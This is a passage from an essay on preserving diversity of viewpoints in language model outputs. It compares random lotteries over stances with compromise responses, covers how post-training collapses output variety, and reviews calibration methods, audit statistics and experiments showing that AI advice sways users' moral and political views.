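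The restricted version produced readable text. At β = 1, it lowered the average divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero would be a perfect match. Most of the mismatch remained, although in theory the match should be exact. The responses also became more than twice as long.

A perfect match would still not guarantee each group its share. Suppose 70% of residents rank the responses A, C, B and 30% rank them B, C, A. If labelers compare every pair equally often, preference matching produces A about 53% of the time, C 30% and B 17%. C is nobody's favourite but appears 30% of the time, while the 30% of residents who prefer B get it only 17% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model treats all the comparisons as noisy judgments from a single population, so it can't represent two camps with opposite rankings.

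### Where post-training removes variety

Rewards explain only part of the loss. A *base model* has learned to continue text, and *post-training* turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. Preference training and then reinforcement learning often follow.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed these stages in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested 13 versions on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. They measured variety of meaning by using a program to represent each response as a list of numbers and averaging the distances between the lists. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

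| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before preference training, when it learned to imitate reasoning written by only two other models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the narrowness of those examples. The Instruct version learned from a broader set of sources and kept more variety at that stage, then lost much of it in preference training. The last stage had little effect on average, even though it had no penalty to keep the model close to a reference policy. Its rewards came from checks such as whether a mathematical answer was correct, so this result is weak evidence about what happens when the reward is popularity.

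Jang and colleagues tested something closer to a lottery by giving models target distributions and measuring how far their answers were from the target. They used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match, and 0.3 for a model that should answer A 70% of the time but always answers A. For OLMo-2, the average distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained much further on text and code had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than its base model's 0.20, while the version trained to follow instructions had a distance of 0.54.

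Developers can't solve the problem by going back to the base model. Base models vary less than the text they learned from when they write short passages. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared short continuations of the same openings. By their measure, OLMo's training data contained the equivalent of 339 distinct continuations and its unrestricted samples contained 297. Over longer texts, base models vary too much. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that tokens become harder to predict as a text grows, because early mistakes lead to later ones. Training on instructions reduces this drift but leaves the largest models too predictable.

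### Varied wording, varied stances

Counting distinct phrases can overstate the variety of a model's views, because a model could praise car-free streets in a hundred different ways and never argue against them. When Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on story writing, the Think version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Measuring distances in meaning can also miss disagreement, because two responses on the same topic may score as similar even if they reach opposite conclusions. So Karouzos and colleagues checked whether pairs of responses contradicted each other. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think version lost 78% of its variety of meaning, but its responses still tended to contradict each other, while the Instruct version's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the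 contradictions came from a real range of stances or from incoherence.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gave an earlier, more optimistic account. It classified stances directly, using 434 controversial questions that a model could answer with yes or no. The researchers drew five responses to each question from several versions of Llama 2, and GPT-4 labeled each response "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat version was much more likely to present both sides, and it did so more consistently. Its responses averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. The researchers concluded that training had removed unhelpful material and moved the useful variety into each response. On this view, the apparent loss of diversity across samples is partly a move from a mixture to a compromise.

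That was a reasonable reading of models from 2023, but later results suggest that single responses don't cover everything. On average, the responses that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested left out most viewpoints. Karouzos and colleagues examined how much variety was lost because the model stopped giving wrong answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one coding task and 83% on a test of following instructions. Those tasks have checkable answers, so the results show that training can discard good alternatives, but not that it discards political views.

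A very short response has no room for more than one answer. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses across all models. For example, "Everest" made up 96% of the answers for mountains. Few people care which mountain a model names, but the result suggests that asking several models isn't a dependable way to get a mixture.

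### Opinion questions without a majority

*Demographic Pluralism* defines *majority-default collapse* as a model concentrating probability on one option when many people choose others. The problem could affect most survey questions, since no option had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in the paper's main dataset.

The researchers asked four small open models to answer as people from each country would. The models' answers had average Jensen–Shannon distances of 0.32 to 0.42 from the survey results, where 0 is a perfect match. Averaging over many generated perspectives lowered these to between 0.27 and 0.29. In one example, where the most popular option had only 30% support, the distance fell from 0.169 to 0.019. But the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which sharpens a model's probabilities, so some of the concentration in the models' answers may come from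 this setting rather than from training.

Jang and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 and still found very little variation. They had it play people of various ages, incomes and political parties, and asked the same persona the same opinion question 50 times. For 57% of the combinations of persona and question, the answer never changed. A real person might be just as consistent, so this isn't necessarily an error. But when they pooled answers from 100 personas, the result had a total variation distance of 0.46 from American survey data. Asking GPT-4o once to describe the distribution of opinion, without personas, cut the distance to 0.22.

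### Why raising the temperature doesn't restore the target

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds between any two tokens by T. In the simplest case, this would exactly reverse preference collapse. If each response were a single token, the reference policy gave both responses equal probability and β were 0.1, a temperature of 10 would turn the 98–2 split back into 60–40.

Real models collapse by different amounts on different questions. The log-odds of a 70–30 mixture are log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap in log-probability between the top two tokens ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. Producing a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 4.4 for a gap of 3.75 and about 16.5 for a gap of 14. The interface they used allowed at most 2. Raising the temperature also always moves a two-way split toward 50–50, so the developer would have to know where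 to stop for each question.

Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely. Suppose a model's second valid token is 14 below the first in log-odds, and 10,000 useless tokens are each 25 below the first. At a temperature of 1, the useless tokens together have less than a millionth of the probability. At 16.5, the two valid tokens are in the right 70–30 proportion, but the useless tokens have more than 99.9% of the probability.

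Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied this trade-off in 14 models and distinguished two faults. *Order miscalibration* means some invalid tokens rank above valid ones, so any rule that keeps only the top tokens either drops valid tokens or keeps invalid ones. *Shape miscalibration* means the model gives too much probability to a few valid tokens and leaves the other valid ones in a long tail full of errors. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if nearly every text must be valid, diversity falls by about half or more at each step where the model has a real choice, whatever the temperature. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5, a fairly recent model, kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

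This theorem concerns models that should produce a huge number of texts equally often. Choosing randomly between two stances takes only one random choice, so it doesn't lose half its diversity at every step. But a temperature high enough to randomize the stance would also randomize the spelling and grammar of everything that follows.

### Training for the right frequencies

Training a model to imitate examples can preserve a mixture of responses. If 70% of the training examples for a prompt have response A and 30% have response B, and the model gives A with probability q, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Pure reward maximization doesn't favor an intermediate q in this way.

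*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses this property. It gathers more than 90 tasks in which many answers are legitimate, including opinion surveys, random draws and sets of poems. Each training text begins with a description of the task, usually followed by a shuffled series of answers. The model learns only from predicting the answers. It has only the description to go on when it predicts the first answer, so it does best by giving each possible answer the probability it has in the data. Predicting later answers teaches it to adjust to the earlier ones in the series.

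They tested the method on datasets kept out of training. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers to GlobalOpinionQA, an international survey collection. Lower divergence is better.

| Model | Base | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

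Across three models and seven datasets, models trained with Spectrum Tuning did better than their base models in 10 of the 21 comparisons, about the same in 10 and worse in one. They also put more than 90% of the probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the base models. But Sorensen and colleagues did not train these models as chat assistants, and the models generally did worse on standard capability tests than versions with ordinary post-training. The survey tests also used lists of short answers, so they don't show that a model would write essays for and against car-free streets in the right proportions.

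Training on random numbers can help as well. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one number from a stated probability distribution. One version trained the models on the correct probability of every possible next token, and the other trained them to imitate numbers drawn from the distribution. Both methods reduced the typical error by a factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution that the training left out, including choices among six outcomes with stated probabilities.

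Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. When asked repeatedly for things like a random city or animal, Gemma 3 27B gave different answers only 5.8% of the time before training with exact probabilities and 40.1% afterward. Eight of the 12 models improved significantly on this test, but three got worse. Arithmetic reasoning also suffered, perhaps because the training rewarded short answers without any reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues tried adjusting the temperature instead, but no setting let the original models match the fine-tuned ones on both validity and accuracy. They didn't test political stances.

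### Auditing a lottery

Checking a lottery requires many responses to the same question, because a single response reveals almost nothing about frequencies. The auditor should use the model as users encounter it, with the same hidden instructions, temperature and output format, and start a new conversation each time. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) retested 144 cases where a model had repeatedly given an unusual answer. Asking for the answer in JSON, a format for passing data between programs, significantly changed the distribution of answers in 53% of them.

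The next step is to sort the responses by stance, with categories for balanced responses and refusals. People should check a sample of the labels, because classification errors can look like unfairness. If a classifier mislabels 10% of the responses on each side as belonging to the other, a perfect 70–30 mixture will appear to be 66–34.

Suppose the target is for 70% of responses to favor expanding car-free streets and 30% to oppose it. Out of 200 responses, 164 are for, 20 are against and 16 are balanced. The frequencies are 82%, 10% and 8%, which differ from the target by 12, 20 and 8 points. Half the sum of these differences is 20 points, so a fifth of the responses would have to change to match the target.

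An audit should find some distance from the target even if the lottery is perfect. The earlier formula for the spread in the responses one user sees also applies to an audit. For a 70–30 lottery, it gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points with 200 draws and 1 point with 2,000. With 200 draws, a perfect lottery would miss its target by about 2.6 points on average, so a distance of 3 points would be little evidence of a flaw, while a distance of 20 would be strong evidence of one.

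Total collapse is much easier to detect. If a model opposes the expansion 30% of the time, as it is supposed to, the chance that none of 20 draws opposes it is less than one in a thousand. A developer could therefore screen many questions with 20 draws each and use the large samples only for those that pass.

The auditor should report results for each wording of a question separately, since a balanced average can hide the fact that the model gives a fixed answer to each wording. Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity to wording in a method for simulating surveys, randomly changing the phrasing and the order of the options between calls to the model. That reduced the distance from the survey data by 21%. A developer could add such changes too, but would still have to check how often the model gives each answer.

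### Drawing the choice outside the model

The developer can avoid most of these problems by making the random choice in ordinary software. For a 70–30 mixture, the software draws a number between 0 and 1, then prompts the model to argue for the expansion if the number is below 0.7 and against it otherwise. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that when someone has written down the distribution, a random number generator uses fewer resources than fine-tuning and samples from the distribution exactly.

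The random number has to come from outside the model's own text. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. Instructions to work through a sampling procedure step by step barely helped, because the procedure depended on similarly skewed numbers. The average distance from the target was 0.48 with these instructions and 0.52 with a plain request. A model with a programming tool could call a real random number generator, provided it used the result.

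An outside draw has practical advantages too. The developer can change the proportions without retraining, keep the same stance throughout a conversation, or replace independent draws with a fair sequence of turns. The software can also log every draw, so an auditor can check the lottery directly instead of estimating its proportions from samples. The system that Halpern and colleagues propose for pairwise calibrated rewards also makes its random choice outside the language models.

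The model still has to follow the instruction. If it writes a balanced response in one fifth of the cases where it should argue against the expansion, the opponents' share falls from 30% to 24%. The model also has to argue equally well for both sides. This seems achievable, since the one-sided responses that GPT-5.4 wrote for Stray and colleagues were about equally popular with the sides they favored.

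Choosing among finished responses is less reliable. Wu and Farnia's correction generates several candidates for each prompt and gives more weight to the unusual ones, but it can't add a stance that is missing from all the candidates. If a model opposes the expansion in 1% of its responses, it would take 100 attempts on average to get one that does.

Requests with no list of positions are harder. A short story about a mayor may favour one side on car-free streets even though the user didn't ask about them. The developer can't write an instruction for every such choice, and Baldelli and colleagues see such cases as the main use for calibration training. Alternatively, the model could estimate the distribution of opinion and software could draw from the estimate. GPT-4o was good at describing distributions it had been given, with an average error of 0.03. But on the survey questions, where it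 had to supply the opinions itself, the error was 0.22, and an exact draw from that estimate would reproduce the error.

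## Choosing by the kind of question

Even a developer who can run an exact lottery has reason to choose between a lottery and a compromise based on the kind of question. A lottery on every question would give the wrong date for a battle whenever the draw fell on people who misremember it. If every response were a compromise, every bedtime story would have the same blend of genres.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) take this approach to variety in general in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They sort prompts into eight kinds and define what counts as a meaningful difference between two responses of each kind. For a question with one correct answer, no difference counts. Solutions to a maths problem can differ in method but not in the result, stories can differ in plot or genre, and advice can differ in the view it takes. Their system identifies the kind of prompt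 and asks the model for responses that differ in the way defined for that kind. In a small test, 22 people judged 105 pairs of responses, and the half who had seen these definitions largely agreed with the half who hadn't on which pairs differed meaningfully.

This classification shows where views should vary, but a developer could still put the variety inside one response or spread it across many.

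### Features that decide the method

The most important feature of a question is whether it has a correct answer, because no group is entitled to a share of false responses. If several answers are defensible, the choice depends largely on how good the best compromise is. Maximizing Nash welfare means always giving that compromise if no group would prefer random dictatorship. The response format must also allow a compromise.

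The harm from one bad draw can outweigh a good average. Suppose a response from a user's own side is worth 1 and one from the other side is worth −L. A coin toss between them is worth (1 − L)/2 on average. That is 0.5 if the other side's response is merely useless (L = 0), 0.2 if L is 0.6, and 0 if L is 1, in which case any compromise with a positive value is better. Frequency matters too, because only someone who asks often gets close to the average. Mixtures therefore suit the frequent, low-stakes decisions that Aziz and colleagues had in mind. When someone asks often about something with high stakes, a compromise is usually better, because later good draws may not undo the harm from a bad one.

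| Question | Good compromise? | Room for several views? | Cost of a bad draw | Same person asks often? | Correct answer? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story prompt | Rarely | Little | Low | Often | No | Mix |
| One-word opinion item | No | No | Usually low | Rarely | No | Mix, if the format can't change |
| Moral dilemma | Usually | Yes | High | Rarely | Disputed | Compromise |
| Disputed fact | Not needed | Yes | High | Varies | Yes | Same answer for everyone |

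When a parent asks for a bedtime story, choosing a genre at random can serve every family better than blending genres. Suppose equal numbers of families prefer adventure, comedy and quiet realism. Each values its favourite at 1, the other two at 0.3, and a blend of all three at 0.4. A random draw gives every family an average of 0.53, compared with 0.4 for the blend. A parent who dislikes the story can ask for another. The developer only has to remove stories unsuitable for children before the draw.

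Some questions call for a one-word answer, such as "Should the city expand its car-free streets? Answer yes or no." A researcher simulating a survey needs answers in the population's proportions. For other users, adding a label such as "disputed" is still the best solution. If the format can't change, randomizing between "yes" and "no" is the only way to give the minority any answers it agrees with, and a bare "yes" does little harm to an opponent because it contains no argument.

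The draw has to be between positions on the expansion rather than between the words "yes" and "no". If another user asks whether the streets should stay open to cars, "yes" favours the opponents. If the two wordings were equally common, a model that answered "yes" 70% of the time to both would support the expansion in only half its answers. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns of a similar problem in moral advice: two users who ask about the same facts in opposite terms may get opposite guidance, each stated with confidence.

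For the moral dilemma, suppose a nurse asks whether to report a colleague who sometimes drinks before work. The nurse will probably act on the answer once and can't take the report back. A good response can explain what is at stake for the patients and the colleague, and give conditional advice, such as to report at once if patients are in danger. Under a lottery, one nurse would get advice to report and another in the same position would get advice to keep quiet.

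A response that covers several perspectives also guards against one-sided accounts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' moral judgments were fairly stable when irrelevant details changed but highly sensitive to the story's point of view.

Suppose residents disagree about whether shops lost customers after nearby streets closed to cars. If sales records show that they didn't, the model should say so to everyone, even if 30% of residents believe otherwise. If the records are unclear, it should state the uncertainty. If the evidence makes a loss 70% likely, saying "70% likely" has an expected squared error of 0.21. Always saying that shops lost customers has an error of 0.30. Saying it 70% of the time and denying it 30% of the time has the highest error, 0.42.

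Jain and colleagues similarly warn that adding variety carelessly could lead a model to misrepresent history. Whether the closures were worth the lost sales is a separate question about values, and a response can survey views on it after stating the facts.

### Asking again until the answer suits

Users can get around a lottery by asking again. With the usual 70–30 mixture, an opponent of car-free streets has an 83% chance of getting response B within five tries. If everyone kept asking until they got their own side's response, the proportions would be right, but nobody would end up with the other side's argument.

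The proportions also change if one camp is more persistent. Suppose every opponent keeps trying until they get B, while supporters accept their first response. All the opponents, who are 30% of users, end up with B. So do 30% of the supporters, who are another 21% of users. In total, 51% of users end up with the minority's response.

There is nothing wrong with this if someone just wants to read the case against the expansion, because they could have asked for it directly. They would also see the case for it 2.3 times on average before getting the one they wanted. It becomes a problem when someone presents the result as the model's own verdict, perhaps in a screenshot. Labelling the response as one side of a debate would make a screenshot less useful for that purpose.

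The developer can also fix the draw for each user by calculating the random number from the user's account and the topic, so that asking again gives the same stance. The software must then recognize the topic when the user rewords the question, and people can still open new accounts. Fixing the draw also removes the benefit of asking often, because an opponent's chance of never getting B stays at 70% after ten tries instead of falling to 2.8%. Fixing it for one conversation or for a month would be a reasonable middle course.

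### Two users with opposite answers

Under a 70–30 lottery, two people who ask the same question get opposite stances 42% of the time. If they compare answers, they may suspect that the model judged them by their names or past questions. They can't tell from two responses whether the draw was fair, but they could check it with a published rule and a log of the draws. People who know about the lottery might even find the comparison useful. For example, a class of 30 students could use their answers to start a debate, since about 21 would get the case for car-free streets and about 9 the case against.

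This reply is weaker for personal advice. Two nurses with the same problem don't benefit from a debate over their two answers. Each reasonably expected the model's best advice, and explaining that the draw was fair doesn't give them that.

### How opinionated advice sways people

Under a lottery over stances, each user is swayed in a random direction. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, studied an accidental version of this. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others.

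They then showed each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers and asked them to judge a case of this kind. In the version where stopping a runaway trolley requires pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. About 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but the judgment they thought they would have made also depended on the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers could be smaller.

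Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found a similar influence in two studies with 1,925 people. The advice was about as influential as expert advice, but some decisions were harder to influence, especially those based on negative emotions.

An experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a deliberate lottery. It randomly assigned 124 people to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Each person discussed 20 dilemmas with their assigned version. The two groups began with almost identical moral leanings. Afterwards they differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in attachment to consequences. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the changes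 carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot to shift the same 53 people's moral judgments toward both leniency and strictness. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation.

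Biased models also shifted political opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city budget after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who noticed the bias were still swayed.

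Lyu, Teng, Fisher and their colleagues all told their chatbots to take a side, and participants held whole conversations with them. A single one-sided response would probably have less effect. Neutral responses can also sway people. When Fisher and colleagues asked about two obscure policies that liberals usually support, their neutral model moved members of both parties toward the liberal position.

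A proportional lottery has the advantage here that it can leave the overall split of opinion unchanged. Suppose 70 supporters and 30 opponents of car-free streets ask about them, and the model gives A, the response in favor, 70% of the time and B, the response against, the rest of the time. On average, 21 opponents read A and 21 supporters read B. If each response converts the same fraction of the people who disagree with it, the conversions cancel out. Under a 50–50 mixture, 15 opponents would read A and 35 supporters would read B, so opinion would shift toward the minority view. Always giving A would shift it toward the majority view.

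This balance applies only to the total. If a tenth of those 42 readers changed their minds, about four people in every hundred would hold a different view because of a random number. A response covering both sides might change as many minds, but those people would at least have seen both arguments.

### Telling users about the draw

Disclosure could reduce this influence. In two experiments, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to models instructed to change their political views. Some people first read a short warning that developers can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally.

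In the second experiment, some participants also learned which way the model would argue. This information worked no better than the general warning, with reductions of 3.5 and 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. So telling a reader which side the draw picked may add little to a plain statement that the response is one-sided. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) also found that people were harder to persuade after reading that the model had a political slant.

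Warning people before or after they wrote made no difference to how far slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted their views. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote short essays about topics such as the death penalty, some of them with these suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the views of those who got slanted suggestions moved almost half a point toward the model's position on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of them. About three quarters of those with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A label is therefore more promising for an essay that openly argues one side than for a writing tool.

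None of these experiments involved a disclosed lottery. An honest label would say that the response argues one side, that chance picked the side, and that the other side's case is available on request. Such a label would do no harm in a debating exercise, but it would make the response useless as advice to the nurse, because nobody wants to decide whether to report a colleague by tossing a coin. If readers regularly ask for the other side, the developer might as well put both sides in the first response.

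### When everyone gets the same answer

Giving everyone the same compromise also risks reducing variety. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some people got story ideas from a language model before writing. Readers rated their stories as more creative and enjoyable than the others, but the stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains while the range of stories shrinks.

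The effect can be small, and it depends on how people use the model. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, compared the ideas in essays by 247 people. The average similarity was 0.735 among people who wrote alone, 0.748 among those with one AI assistant, and 0.737 among those with two assistants in different roles. The difference between one assistant and two was just short of statistical significance. Both kinds of help improved the essays, though more of the people with two assistants felt overwhelmed. Everyone with two assistants had the same two roles, so variety within each session may have been enough to keep the essays from converging, without randomizing between responses.

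Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write stories, first alone and then with ChatGPT 3.5. The stories covered a narrower range when the model did all the work and students only approved it than when students came up with the ideas and outlines.

Some claims about uniformity go beyond the evidence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported just two clusters in models' metaphors about time. It found many more clusters, and the metaphors were more varied when the prompt asked for variety. But 80.5% of the 750 responses it collected from 15 models compared time to a river. Time isn't a typical example, though, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

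There is less evidence that a shared compromise narrows opinion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,290 writing sessions and found that people with an AI assistant covered a narrower set of topics than people without one, but the assistants were deliberately positive or critical. A response that fairly surveys different views could even broaden the views of people who had heard only one side.

The clearer danger is that a shared mistake or slant reaches everyone at once. A new version of a model can also change everyone's advice overnight. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

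Personalization is one possible remedy. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to find when personalized assistants would preserve differences between writers that a shared one might erase. But Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalization can create echo chambers. A developer could instead keep both sides in every response and randomly vary the arguments, examples and order in each survey, so that people read different things.

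### Combining exclusion, compromise and a lottery

A developer can combine the two methods by removing unacceptable responses, adding good compromises, and then finding the best lottery over the list.

Removing responses takes judgment, because the filter for unusual reward models that Halpern and colleagues propose can't do it on closely divided questions. Their guarantee applies only if the filter keeps every reward model that disagrees with people up to twice as often as the best possible one. In the MultiPref data, where the average majority is 63%, the best possible reward model disagrees with people 37% of the time, so the filter would have to keep every model that disagrees up to 74% of the time. No model can disagree more than 63% of the time, so the filter would remove nothing.

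The second step can change the result completely. Suppose 60% of residents support the expansion, and C is worth 0.6 to each group. The developer adds response D, which recommends the expansion but suggests how to deal with the opponents' main worries, and response E, which recommends against it but suggests how to deal with the supporters' main worries. Each is worth 0.9 to the side it favours and 0.4 to the other.

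| Responses on the list | Highest Nash welfare | Utilities of groups 1 and 2 | Least any group gets from one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 60%, B 40% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0 |
| A, B and C | Always C | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, B, C, D and E | D 76%, E 24% | 0.78 and 0.52 | 0.40 |

The last lottery combines randomizing with compromise, since it varies the recommendation but every response considers both groups. The developer could also add a bullet-point response of the kind Conitzer and colleagues suggest.

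The minority would still prefer to get C every time, since that gives it 0.60 instead of 0.52. Under egalitarian welfare, the best choice is an even mixture of D and E, which gives both groups 0.65. If the developer requires every response to be worth at least 0.5 to both groups, only C remains. This floor applies to each draw, whereas the harm floors discussed earlier limit average welfare, and it can rule out mixing entirely. The optimization can't determine how high the floor should be or which measure of welfare to use.

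Someone also has to decide who the groups are. The 40% who oppose the expansion may include delivery drivers and people with limited mobility. Response E could satisfy the drivers by proposing loading hours but do nothing for people who can't walk from the nearest parking space. Averaging over both groups would hide this difference.

Sorting questions also takes judgment. "Are car-free streets good for shops?" could be a question about sales figures or about what kind of shops a city should have. A system that treats it as a matter of opinion may draw a response that contradicts the sales records, while one that treats it as a matter of fact may give everyone the same answer even though residents reasonably disagree.
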